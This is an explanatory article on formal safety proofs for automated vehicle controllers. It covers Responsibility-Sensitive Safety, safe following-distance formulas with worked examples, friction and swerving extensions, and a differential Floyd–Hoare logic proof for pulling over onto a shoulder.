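# Formal safety guarantees for automated driving when other road users change speed

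## What a safety proof for a driving controller claims

A formal safety guarantee for an automated vehicle is a mathematical proof that the vehicle's controller, the software that decides when to steer, accelerate and brake, avoids collisions as long as stated assumptions hold. Such proofs are part of formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove properties of programs instead of only testing them. Many of the assumptions concern other road users and are outside the designers' control, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, whether the car behind keeps its distance, and whether traffic in the next lane holds its speed.

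Interest in such proofs grew partly because road testing takes so long to show that a system is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, estimate the distances required in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, so a fleet travelling at 30 miles per hour would have to cover more than 30 million miles to show that it is as safe. To show that it is a thousand times safer, which they think society will demand, it would need 30 billion miles. Even then, the result could be due to luck, because a system with accident probability *p* per hour has a chance of at least e⁻², about 13 per cent, of driving 1/*p* hours without an accident. The testing would also have to start again after any change to the planning software.

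A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, however rare. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, add that a written proof states each assumption so that outsiders can scrutinise it.

### One car following another

Take two cars in a single lane, with the automated one behind. It is the ego vehicle, the only one that the controller moves; the car in front is an "other vehicle". A proof about this scene has these parts:

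- The **state** is the list of quantities that matter at one instant, here the positions and speeds of both cars.
- The **precondition** is what must be true of the state when the manoeuvre starts. Here the gap must exceed a safe following distance, which a formula gives from the two speeds and some limits on braking and reaction time.
- The **assumption** is a statement about the surroundings that the proof takes as given for the whole drive: the front car never reverses, and never brakes harder than a stated limit.
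- The **guarantee** is what the proof shows to hold at every moment in the meantime, namely that the ego vehicle stays behind the front car.
- The **goal** is what must be true at the end. The ego vehicle might simply have to stop, or it might have to stop beyond a chosen point on the road.

Eberhart and colleagues write all this in one line, *A* : [*P*] α [*Q*] : *G*, where α is the driving program, *A* the assumption, *P* the precondition, *Q* the goal and *G* the guarantee. It means that if α starts in any state where *P* is true, *G* holds for as long as *A* does. If *A* holds to the end, α eventually finishes, in a state where *Q* is true. So if the front car breaks the assumption ten seconds into the drive, the proof covers only those ten seconds.

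Their version of the two-car example also shows that guaranteeing the goal can require a stronger assumption about the front car. If the front car always stays above some minimum speed, the ego vehicle can reach its target point and stop there without a collision. If the only assumptions are limits on the front car's braking and acceleration, and the ego vehicle brakes to a halt once the front car becomes too slow, the proof still guarantees no collision, but the ego vehicle may stop short of the target.

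The precondition is useful because it involves only present quantities. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as reducing a problem about the future to a condition that the vehicle can check now. The reduction works only because the assumption excludes some physically possible futures, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly.

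### Why no proof can promise zero collisions

A safety proof for a driving controller has to assume something about how other drivers behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with the example of a car on a multi-lane road with other cars close on every side. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. The car in the middle has no such action, because braking, speeding up or swerving cannot prevent a neighbour from driving into it. Engineers cannot solve the problem by keeping the car out of such positions, since these occur on every highway with more than two lanes.

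They therefore prove a weaker claim, that the vehicle should never be part of the cause of a collision, though it will sometimes be in one. They define "cause" using tort law, the law on compensation for harm, and its duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when doing something that could hurt others. A human driver meets this duty by making reasonable worst-case assumptions about everyone else. For example, the driver allows for sudden braking ahead but not for every physically possible act, because then driving would be impossible. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is their attempt to express one interpretation of that duty in mathematics.

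"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets three conditions for a good interpretation of the law. It should match how people understand the law, it should be possible to prove that a vehicle follows it, and it should leave the vehicle able to drive in traffic. The last condition rules out some very cautious interpretations, such as allowing a lane change only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed. In most countries, a car that followed this rule would block the road.

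RSS starts from five rules, which Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains with everyday cases:

1. Do not hit the car in front. Keep enough room to stop if it suddenly brakes.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. Cars need a safe distance sideways as well as lengthways.
3. Right of way is something others give you. If another car has run a red light and is blocking the junction, a green light does not entitle you to hit it.
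4. Be cautious where you cannot see well. Near a school at drop-off time, a child may step out from between parked cars.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must, even if that means crossing a lane line.

Hasuo points out that the rules both bind the ego vehicle and supply the assumptions that a proof makes about everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, on roads whose lanes share one geometry, nobody collides if all drivers follow the rules. Hasuo thinks it unrealistic to expect zero accidents in practice, because human drivers will break the rules. When an accident happens, the rules help to settle who was responsible.

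Unlike the other rules, Rule 5 applies after another road user has already misbehaved. The ego vehicle must then look for an evasive manoeuvre, which it plans by predicting that the offending car will keep its current acceleration, or stay stopped once it has braked to a halt. If the other driver does something else, a collision can still happen, and no theorem shows that the attempt to avoid one will succeed.

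The protection this weaker guarantee gives depends on the limits it assumes for other road users. If the car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer applies, and the ego vehicle may hit it and injure passengers without being to blame under the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to choose the limits, because assuming harder braking also means longer gaps and slower traffic.

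Regulators have drawn a similar line in words. UN Regulation 157, the 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping, forbids an active system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The text, as reproduced by the legal site Lexploria, also requires almost exactly what rule 5 requires. Which collisions count as preventable depends on the driver model used. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles (2022)*, a study in the repository of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared four such models. In RSS and the regulation's own two models, the driver either does nothing or brakes hard. The researchers designed the fourth model, in which the driver eases off early when trouble looks likely, and found that this anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable cases.

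In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft's standard is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is close to the duty of care. The UN's accompanying guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and does not presume that any one method is better. One of the new instruments, a draft UN Regulation, was sent to governments on 30 July 2026. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), it will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

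### Valid, true and useful

A safety proof raises three separate questions that people often confuse: whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether the assumptions are true on the road, and whether the vehicle still gets where it was going.

Mathematicians can check whether the conclusion follows, as can a proof checker, a program that verifies each step. But a valid proof can still approve a bad controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens with a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. The paper's model repeats a loop in which the environment places an obstacle, one controller requests an acceleration, a safety controller accepts or overrides the request, and the car moves for a short time. The model assumes that the obstacle always appears far enough ahead for the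 car to stop. That seems fair, since no controller could cope with an obstacle that appears at the bumper.

In the model, the obstacle gets a new position on every pass through the loop. Suppose a faulty safety controller checks only whether full acceleration would carry the car past the obstacle before the next pass. It lets the car race forward. The next pass still assumes enough room to stop, so the obstacle must be further away, and this repeats on each later pass. The theorem is true because the car never hits anything in the model, but on a real road the obstacle would stay where it is and the car could hit it.

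Selvaraj and colleagues describe a second error, in which the assumptions are so tight that the car can do nothing except brake, so any controller passes. They give two conditions on the model that, when met, prevent either error from hiding a faulty controller, and they proved these conditions with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A reader of a safety proof should therefore check what the assumptions allow the other road users to do, as well as whether the steps are correct.

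A safety proof cannot establish that real drivers behave as it assumes. The most direct evidence comes from recordings of ordinary traffic, which show how hard people brake and how closely they follow. The proof also starts from true positions and speeds, but a vehicle has only sensor measurements, and the proof cannot show that these are accurate. Mobileye therefore treats perception errors separately. Its promise that accidents "will never be caused by the AV agent" covers only driving decisions, and for perception it aims for a long average time between failures.

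A guarantee that a car will never drive into anyone does not ensure that it reaches its destination, since a parked car also meets that guarantee. Mobileye observes that on a street with parked vehicles on both sides, the safest system would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, and would hold up everyone behind it. The original form of RSS, collision-avoiding RSS, does not guarantee reaching a destination. A later extension, goal-aware RSS, does, but it needs stronger assumptions about other vehicles' speeds. Its main test case is a vehicle that must cross several lanes and stop at a set place on the shoulder.

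Simulation is the natural way to see how often a proved controller reaches its goal and what it does when simulated drivers break the assumptions, but it is weak evidence about real drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict accident rates very well for one driving policy but fail for a new one that occasionally does something odd and confuses people in a way nobody modelled. Crash and stoppage records from fleets on public roads avoid this problem. They reflect false assumptions, sensor errors and programming mistakes together, so they are the most realistic evidence but also the hardest to trace to any single assumption. For rare events such as deaths, they also require the enormous mileages calculated in 2017.

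### The simplex architecture

Most automated vehicles plan their driving with software too complicated to prove anything about, often with machine learning inside it. The simplex architecture works around this by pairing a capable but unproved controller with a simple fallback controller that has a proof. The capable controller drives as much as possible while a decision module tests a switching condition. When the situation is about to leave the set of states from which the fallback is provably safe, the module switches to the fallback, and it can switch back once there is room again. As both Hasuo and Eberhart and colleagues explain, RSS fits this design, with the RSS condition as the switching test and the proper response, usually braking, as the fallback. The safety of the whole system then depends on the decision module, the fallback and the model of how the car moves, so the capable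 controller can remain a black box. The decision module must switch early, while the fallback's precondition still holds, because the proof assumes a safe gap at the start. RSS rules also exist only for particular driving scenes. Where no rule applies, Hasuo proposes letting the capable controller do its best, with no proof of safety.

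## Hand proofs for following a car that may brake

One car following another in a single lane is the simplest case in which a proof has to allow for a driver who changes speed. Kim and Kim (2023), in *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions*, trace formulas for a safe gap to Kometani and Sasaki, who derived one from Newton's equations of motion in 1959. RSS made the gap the precondition of a theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by hand in 2017. Hasuo set out the proof more fully in 2022. Later work, such as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), verifies RSS formally.

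### The safe following distance

The ego vehicle drives at speed v_r behind a car that drives at speed v_f. Four limits describe what can happen next:

- **ρ**, the response time, is the longest delay between the moment the front car starts to brake and the moment the ego vehicle does.
- **a_max** is the hardest the ego vehicle may accelerate during that delay.
- **b_min** is the least braking that the ego vehicle applies after the delay. Hasuo interprets it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
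- **b_max** is the hardest the front car will ever brake, as in an emergency stop.

Only b_max concerns another driver. The ego vehicle's designers can enforce the other three in software, as long as the road gives enough grip.

The worst moment for the front car to make an emergency stop is while the ego vehicle is accelerating. The derivation starts there and adds up the distances:

1. During the response time, the ego vehicle covers v_r ρ at its original speed and a further ½ a_max ρ² because it speeds up.
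2. It is now travelling at v_r + a_max ρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v² / (2b) to stop, so the ego vehicle covers another (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min).
3. Meanwhile, the front car covers v_f² / (2 b_max) before it stops. The ego vehicle can use this stretch of road too, so it comes off the total.

The smallest safe gap between the bumpers is therefore

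d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. If the front car brakes more gently than b_max, or does not brake at all, it is further along the road at every moment, so the same gap is still enough.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. This requires b_min to be smaller than b_max, meaning that the front car brakes harder than the ego vehicle. If the front car is faster at first, the gap grows for a while. Once the ego vehicle is faster, it stays faster until it stops, and the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough. Hasuo calls the condition that b_min is smaller than b_max crucial. In the 2017 paper it appears only partway through the proof, not in the statement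 of the result.

### Why the rear car never hits the front one

The formula covers a single emergency, and a rule called the proper response extends it to a drive with many. When the gap shrinks to d, the ego vehicle may do anything for a time ρ except accelerate harder than a_max. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The only requirement on the front car is that it never brakes harder than b_max.

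The proof that this prevents every collision is by induction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the drive into stretches of time and show that no stretch contains a collision and that each one ends in a state from which the next can safely begin:

1. The ego vehicle starts from a standstill, and it sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap would have to fall below d before the bumpers could touch.
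3. When the gap reaches d, the proper response begins. The formula already allows for a full response time and for the hardest braking the front car may do, so the ego vehicle can brake to a standstill without touching it.
4. This stretch ends when the gap is safe again, which leads back to step 2, or when the ego vehicle has stopped. A stopped car cannot run into anything, and it waits until step 1 allows it to set off.

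The guarantee holds even if the front car repeatedly slows down and speeds up without warning, as long as that car never brakes harder than b_max.

The argument also extends to several cars. The ego vehicle calculates the highest acceleration that each car permits and keeps to the lowest of these values. This works because each rule sets only an upper limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the front car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, it could face contradictory demands, and the proof would have to consider all the cars at once. The drawback is that the ego vehicle does nothing to protect itself from a driver behind who follows too closely.

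In the 2017 proof, braking reaches b_min instantly after the response time, whereas in a comfortable stop it builds up gradually. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, instead allow any braking profile, meaning any rule that determines a car's future speed from its present speed and acceleration. If the rear car never goes faster than its profile and the front car never goes slower than its own, much the same induction shows that they do not collide. The profile they recommend increases braking steadily up to b_min, so that a driver-assistance system can step in early without jolting anyone. The front car must still brake no harder than b_max.

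### A worked example

This example illustrates the formula with original calculations, not figures from the papers. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, a_max is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². Hasuo quotes the same sample values, except for a response time of 0.3 s.

In half a second the ego vehicle covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from there at 4 m/s² takes another 55.1 m, so it needs 65.4 m in all. The front car takes 25 m to stop, which leaves a safe gap of 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. The next table shows how much the gap depends on what the front car might do.

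| What the front car might do | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Hold exactly 20 m/s | 0.4 m |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Stop instantly | 65.4 m |

In the first row, the ego vehicle only has to lose the 1 m/s that it gained during the response time, and it closes in on the front car by less than 40 cm while doing so. About 99 per cent of the 40.4 m gap is needed because the front car may brake, so assuming that other vehicles hold their speed removes almost the whole safety margin in this case.

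Some safety systems in ordinary cars have been based on a similar assumption. As of 2018, automatic emergency braking acted on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed and so treats both speeds as constant. *Vision Zero* gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind one at 9.99 m/s. A system that brakes two seconds before a predicted collision would not brake until the cars were 2 cm apart.

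The third row of the table shows what happens when the assumption about b_max is wrong. If the ego vehicle keeps the 40.4 m gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap is 5 m too short. If the ego vehicle brakes at exactly 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 6 m/s. It would avoid the collision by braking at 4.4 m/s², which most cars can easily do on a dry road. The guarantee therefore no longer holds when the assumption is wrong, but a crash is not certain. However, the proof does not establish whether the ego vehicle will brake harder than b_min, and harder braking raises the risk that the car behind will hit it.

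The two-second gap is also specific to this speed. At 30 m/s with the same limits, the formula gives 79.1 m, or about 2.6 seconds of driving, because stopping distances grow with the square of the speed.

### How cautious the limits should be

The ego vehicle cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, so somebody has to choose b_max. A higher value is safer but requires a longer gap. With no limit, the ego vehicle must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not then flow normally. In the worked example, a lane of 4.5 m vehicles all keeping the safe gap carries about 1,600 vehicles an hour with b_max at 8 m/s², about 1,440 at 10 m/s², and about 1,030 if the front car might stop instantly.

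Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, doubt that any single braking limit holds for every car. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), which is above the 8 m/s² in the example. Owners also fit better brakes and tyres. Regulators could require cars to limit their own braking, but too strict a limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes.

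The gap also shrinks if the ego vehicle performs better, which requires no further assumptions about other drivers. In the worked example, cutting the response time from 0.5 to 0.3 s shortens the gap by 6.2 m, and never accelerating during the response time shortens it by 5.4 m. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens it by 18.4 m, but the harder braking is worse for the passengers and the car behind. Building the braking up over 0.8 s, as in *Vision Zero*, adds about 8 m.

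In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried the second of these reductions because they considered RSS too conservative. They replaced a_max with the ego vehicle's actual acceleration a moment earlier and added a small gap for standing traffic. On 6,146 car-following scenes recorded in Shanghai, the modified controllers drove faster on average and kept closer to the car in front than controllers with the original formula. The change also made the acceleration less stable, and the researchers had to adjust the controllers to compensate. The theorem covers the shorter gap only if the ego vehicle does not accelerate harder than the substituted value during the response time, so its software has to enforce that limit.

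### Reversing cars and sudden obstacles

The single-lane proof also assumes that no car moves backwards. If a car rolls back down a hill or reverses quickly into a parking space, a following car that kept a safe distance can still hit it. RSS has a separate rule for two vehicles moving towards each other. Both must brake, the one travelling against the lane's direction must brake harder, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including response times.

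The other assumption is that nothing appears suddenly in the lane. Hasuo's comet stands for events so improbable that nobody would blame the ego vehicle for a crash. Koopman and colleagues list less exotic events, such as a boulder falling in front of the lead car, or a truck spilling its load of slime eels and making the road slippery. Other drivers can also violate the assumption by cutting in too close, or by swerving out of the lane and revealing a much slower car ahead. In both cases the gap to the new front car is unsafe from the first moment, so the precondition fails and the theorem does not apply.

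RSS deals with cutting in by assigning responsibility. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. In a cut-in, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the car cutting in has to stop moving sideways. If it doesn't, the ego vehicle is not to blame, but RSS does not guarantee that the ego vehicle will avoid a collision.

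### What slopes, bends and ice do to the proof

Koopman and colleagues examined the formula in a project supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. Their first finding was that the formula can fail when b_min is not smaller than b_max. An ego vehicle with much better brakes than the car in front can hit that car while both are still braking, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the other's.

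If the ego vehicle in the worked example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 5 m/s², the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, which would let the cars drive bumper to bumper. The true figure is 2.9 m, because the ego vehicle gains on the front car during the response time and needs a moment longer to match its speed. Koopman and colleagues add a formula for this case that finds the gap at the moment when the two speeds are equal. This fully answers the objection. The objection also does not arise if designers keep b_min below b_max, which *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* states as an explicit constraint.

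Their broader objection is harder to answer. The formula treats b_min and b_max as fixed numbers, whereas a car's real braking depends on the road:

- **Friction** sets an upper limit. On a flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a typical value for snow, no car can brake harder than about 2 m/s². An ego vehicle there cannot deliver the 4 m/s² of the worked example.
- **Slope** matters because gravity pulls a car downhill and the car also presses less firmly on the road. On the same snow, a 10 per cent descent cancels about half of the remaining braking.
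- **Curves** use up grip that the car could otherwise spend on braking. A bend with a radius of 200 m at 20 m/s takes 2 m/s² of sideways grip, which is already slightly more than the snow can provide.

Poor grip is most dangerous when only the car behind has it. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. If we change the worked example so that snow limits both cars to braking at 2 m/s², a gap of 20.5 m is enough, because the front car also needs a long way to stop. If only the front car finds good grip and brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 95.5 m.

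To be safe everywhere, a vehicle would have to calculate its following gap from the worst values it could ever meet. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gaps for two cars at 25 m/s. If both have good brakes on a good surface, the ego vehicle needs about 40 m. If it is on ice and there is no limit on how hard the front car might brake, it needs 727 m. Other road users would not accept such a gap on a warm summer day.

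They propose dividing the vehicle's operating conditions into many narrow ranges, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety separately for each. Software then decides which range applies. Each proof remains valid, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the software has picked the right range. The software can use indirect evidence to decide, for example by assuming ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather before any sensor detects it.

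Later researchers have put part of this into the formula itself. Kim and Kim multiply both cars' braking limits by the same friction factor. This assumes that both cars are on the same surface, so it leaves out the case of the cleared wheel track. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious and lowers only the ego vehicle's braking limit. Every two seconds, an AI model uses camera images to label the road ahead as dry, wet or snowy, and each label sets a friction value. Braking and steering then share one limit on total grip, which deals with the problem of curves. The model also estimates visibility, and the vehicle leaves a larger gap when visibility is poor.

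In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a front car braked hard to a standstill. A controller whose limits were fixed at dry-road values failed half of its 18 runs on snow. It generally kept enough distance from the front car, but braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. The adaptive version completed all 54 runs on dry, wet and snowy roads.

This is good evidence that the formula can account for friction in time to be useful. It is weaker evidence about real roads, because the AI model's training and test images came from the same simulator. The model has no label for ice, and the formula has no term for slope, though a vehicle could in principle get the slope from a map. The guarantee also now depends on the model's label being correct.

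Conditions that change during a stop are the hardest to deal with. Koopman and colleagues describe an ego vehicle that starts down a steep valley on dry road and meets ice halfway. It slides to the bottom, and the lead car, which failed to climb the other side, slides back into it. The gap was generous for the conditions at the top, and the proof was correct for the limits it assumed. Forecasts and maps can warn a vehicle to choose icy-road limits before it starts the descent. A formula can allow for brakes that overheat during the stop, or for ice that nothing predicted, only if the vehicle drives everywhere as if both were about to happen.

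### Swerving as a second way out

In *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) prove that a car can safely follow at a shorter distance if it can swerve into a free lane or shoulder beside it than if it can only brake. They assume that no car brakes and swerves at the same time and that a car that has changed lanes does not return. Because the front car may swerve too, the following car must also leave enough room to brake behind a swerving car.

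With their parameters, swerving takes less road than braking at speeds above about 8 m/s. For an ego vehicle at 15 m/s, swerving reduces the required gap by 28 to 64 per cent, depending on the front car's speed, and at 20 m/s by 65 to 79 per cent. These savings are large partly because their ego vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, the RSS formula then requires a gap of 79 m. Braking at 4 m/s² would reduce this to 28 m, so swerving could save much less. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020), by the same three researchers, extends the proof from pairs of cars to lines of traffic, with vehicles going back to the RSS braking distance at low speeds.

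Unlike braking, swerving also requires the assumption that the space alongside stays free until the manoeuvre is over. Whether it stays free depends on the speeds of the vehicles in the next lane.

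## A proof of reaching a stopping place when others keep constant speed

An automated vehicle has to change lanes to reach the shoulder, so a proof that it will get there needs an assumption about the traffic it crosses. In July 2022, a team led by Hasuo at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, working with the carmaker Mazda, published such a proof. It assumes that every other vehicle keeps a constant speed until the manoeuvre is over.

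The team's method, goal-aware RSS, pairs a condition with a proper response in each rule, as the original RSS does, but also guarantees that the vehicle has reached a stated goal when the response ends. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), RSS had until then been applied only to simple cases, such as following a car on a road without intersections.

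### The pull-over case

The road has two driving lanes, numbered 1 and 2, and a shoulder, numbered lane 3. Traffic keeps left, as in Japan. The ego vehicle starts in lane 1 and must stop at a marked point on the shoulder. Hasuo, in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, describes this manoeuvre as essential for cars that let the driver look away from the road, because these cars must be able to hand control back.

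Three other vehicles matter:

- The **leader** drives in lane 2.
- The **follower** drives behind the leader in lane 2.
- The **car ahead** drives in lane 1, in front of the ego vehicle.

The ego vehicle can merge between the leader and the follower, or let the follower pass and merge behind it. For simplicity, the team left out merging in front of the leader. The choice is difficult because accelerating past the follower brings the ego vehicle closer to the car ahead and may leave it going too fast to stop at the mark.

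In the team's model, each vehicle has a lane, a position, a speed and an acceleration. A lane change takes up to 3 seconds. During that time the ego vehicle counts as being in both lanes, and it must keep a safe following distance from the vehicles ahead in both. The model ignores sideways positions within a lane, which is reasonable on an uncrowded motorway. Three statements then define the problem:

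- The **safety condition** is that the ego vehicle keeps the safe following distance from every vehicle ahead in any lane it occupies. It also obeys the speed limit and never brakes harder than b_min or accelerates harder than a_max.
- The **assumption** is that the other vehicles stay in their lanes, drive at legal speeds and have zero acceleration.
- The **goal** is that the ego vehicle is in lane 3, at the mark, with speed zero.

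### Why collision-avoiding rules can miss the shoulder

Under collision-avoiding RSS, the ego vehicle must abort a lane change unless there is a safe gap both in front and behind. Neither this rule nor the braking rule for the gap in front depends on where the stopping place is.

A numerical example illustrates the result. The limits and starting positions here and below come from the team's test cases, and the calculations are original. The response time is 0.3 s, a_max is 0.98 m/s², b_min is 2.94 m/s², b_max is 8 m/s², and legal speeds range from 10 to 28 m/s.

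The ego vehicle and the follower both drive at 14 m/s, with the follower 5 m behind and the mark 140 m ahead. The ego vehicle needs a lead of 26.7 m to merge in front of the follower, but the lead stays at 5 m while both hold their speed. The planner keeps trying to change lanes, and the rule stops it each time. After ten seconds the ego vehicle passes the mark without a collision, but still in lane 1.

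The ego vehicle can still reach the stopping place by braking. If it slows to 10 m/s, the follower is a safe 8.8 m ahead after 4.1 s, during which the ego vehicle covers 44 m. The lane changes and the stop take another 47 m, as calculated below. The manoeuvre therefore needs 91 m of the available 140 m, so the ego vehicle can wait about 3.5 s before it must brake. A goal-aware rule includes this deadline. The National Institute of Informatics calls the collision-avoiding behaviour "short-sighted" because it lacks such a plan.

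### A logic for programs that move cars

The team wrote its proofs in differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL), which builds on Floyd–Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s for proving ordinary computer programs correct. A dFHL statement has the form {A} α {B} : S, where A is a precondition, α is a program, B is a goal and S is a safety condition that must be true throughout.

Ordinary programs change their variables in discrete steps, whereas a car's position changes continuously. The programs in dFHL are therefore hybrid programs, which mix the two. They contain the usual assignments, choices and loops, and also an instruction called `dwhile`, which lets quantities change according to equations of motion for as long as a condition is true. This is the program for the final stop on the shoulder:

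```
a := 0;
dwhile (v²/(2·b_min) < y_tgt − y) { y' = v, v' = a };
a := −b_min;
dwhile (v > 0) { y' = v, v' = a }
```

Here y is the ego vehicle's position, v its speed, a its acceleration and y_tgt the position of the mark. The equations in braces mean that position changes at rate v and speed at rate a. The vehicle cruises until the remaining distance equals its stopping distance and then brakes to a standstill.

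dFHL adds a safety condition to Floyd–Hoare logic. Ordinary software usually needs only the right output, but a car could reach the right place after hitting something on the way. dFHL also requires the program to finish. Many versions of Floyd–Hoare logic guarantee only what is true *if* a program finishes, and a car that drove forever would satisfy any such guarantee.

For the pull-over case, A is the RSS condition, α is the proper response and B is the goal. The fourth part contains both the safety condition and the assumption about other vehicles. Eberhart and colleagues later made the assumption a separate part, which produced the five-part statement described earlier.

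To prove something about a stretch of motion, the team looks for one quantity that the motion preserves and another that steadily falls. In the final stop, the useful quantity is the spare distance, y_tgt − y − v²/(2·b_min):

1. While the vehicle cruises, the spare distance shrinks at the rate v, so it reaches zero after a definite time.
2. While the vehicle brakes, it uses up road exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so the spare distance stays at zero.
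3. Meanwhile the speed falls at the rate b_min until it is zero. At that moment the spare distance and the stopping distance are both zero, so the vehicle is at the mark.

The logic also has a rule for joining programs. If {A} α {B} : S and {B} β {C} : S are both true, then running α then β leads from A to C, and S is true throughout. The team used this rule to build the whole manoeuvre from short pieces.

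### Working backwards from the stop

The team split the pull-over into four subgoals:

1. While still in lane 1, get into position for a merge. To merge between the leader and the follower, the ego vehicle needs a safe gap to both and the same speed as the leader. To merge behind the follower, it needs a safe gap to the follower and the legal minimum speed.
2. Be in lane 2.
3. Be on the shoulder.
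4. Be stationary at the mark.

Matching speeds before the merge simplifies the later steps. If the ego vehicle is no faster than the vehicle in front and only cruises or brakes from then on, the gap between them cannot shrink as long as the vehicle in front holds its speed.

They then chose manoeuvres for each subgoal, much as a human driver might:

| Stage | Manoeuvres that the rule allows |
|---|---|
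| Prepare to merge between leader and follower | Accelerate, then brake; accelerate, cruise at the speed limit, then brake; only accelerate; only brake |
| Prepare to merge behind the follower | Brake to the minimum speed, then cruise until the follower is far enough ahead; only brake |
| Change lanes (twice) | Cruise, and start braking if the mark is close enough to require it |
| Stop at the mark | Cruise, then brake at b_min |

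The last task was to find a precondition for each manoeuvre. A precondition has to guarantee that the manoeuvre reaches its subgoal and ends with the next manoeuvre's precondition true. The team had to know the next precondition first, so they started with the final stop and worked backwards.

**The final stop.** The vehicle must be on the shoulder and moving, with

v²/(2·b_min) ≤ y_tgt − y.

The left side is the stopping distance, and the right side is the remaining distance. With b_min at 2.94 m/s², the vehicle needs 17 m to stop from 10 m/s, 33 m from 14 m/s and 133 m from 28 m/s.

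The change from lane 2 to the shoulder requires the same inequality, a safe gap to the vehicle ahead in lane 2, and a speed no higher than that vehicle's. The lane change needs no extra road because the ego vehicle can brake while it moves across, provided it is still moving when the lane change ends. Braking to a stop from 10 m/s takes 3.4 s, slightly longer than the 3 s lane change. From less than about 8.8 m/s, the vehicle would stop astride the line, so it would need more distance than the inequality gives.

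For the change from lane 1 to lane 2, the ego vehicle covers 30 m if it cruises at 10 m/s for 3 s, so it must start at least 47 m before the mark.

The preparation in lane 1 is the most complicated stage because the ego vehicle may accelerate, cruise and brake in turn. The team solved the equations of motion to get its position and speed at the end of the stage, and substituted these into the conditions for the next stage. The precondition also requires a safe gap to the car ahead throughout.

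### The finished rule

The RSS condition for the whole case is that at least one of these preconditions is true. Hasuo paraphrases such a condition as "You can still escape if A is true". The proper response is the sequence of manoeuvres for the true precondition. The rule also includes sequences that start in lane 2 or on the shoulder, so that the fallback in a simplex architecture can take over partway through.

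The team proved that this construction gives a correct rule whenever each piece is correct. They did not prove that the rule covers every situation from which a vehicle could reach the mark. If the condition is false, there may still be a safe way to the shoulder that is not on the list, such as merging in front of the leader. Adding a manoeuvre can only widen the set of situations the rule covers, so later work can extend the rule without invalidating the existing parts.

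The result contains dozens of inequalities and is hard for a person to read, but a computer can check it quickly. Checking one of the more complicated preconditions took about 20 microseconds on an ordinary processor. The team estimated that deriving such a precondition takes an expert several days, and the National Institute of Informatics puts it at a few weeks for a complex scenario.

A computer checked only part of the proof. Mathematica, a symbolic mathematics program, solved the equations and verified that one condition implies another. People wrote the steps in the program logic by hand, with notes that a reviewer can follow. Algebra mistakes are therefore unlikely, but the steps could still fit together incorrectly.

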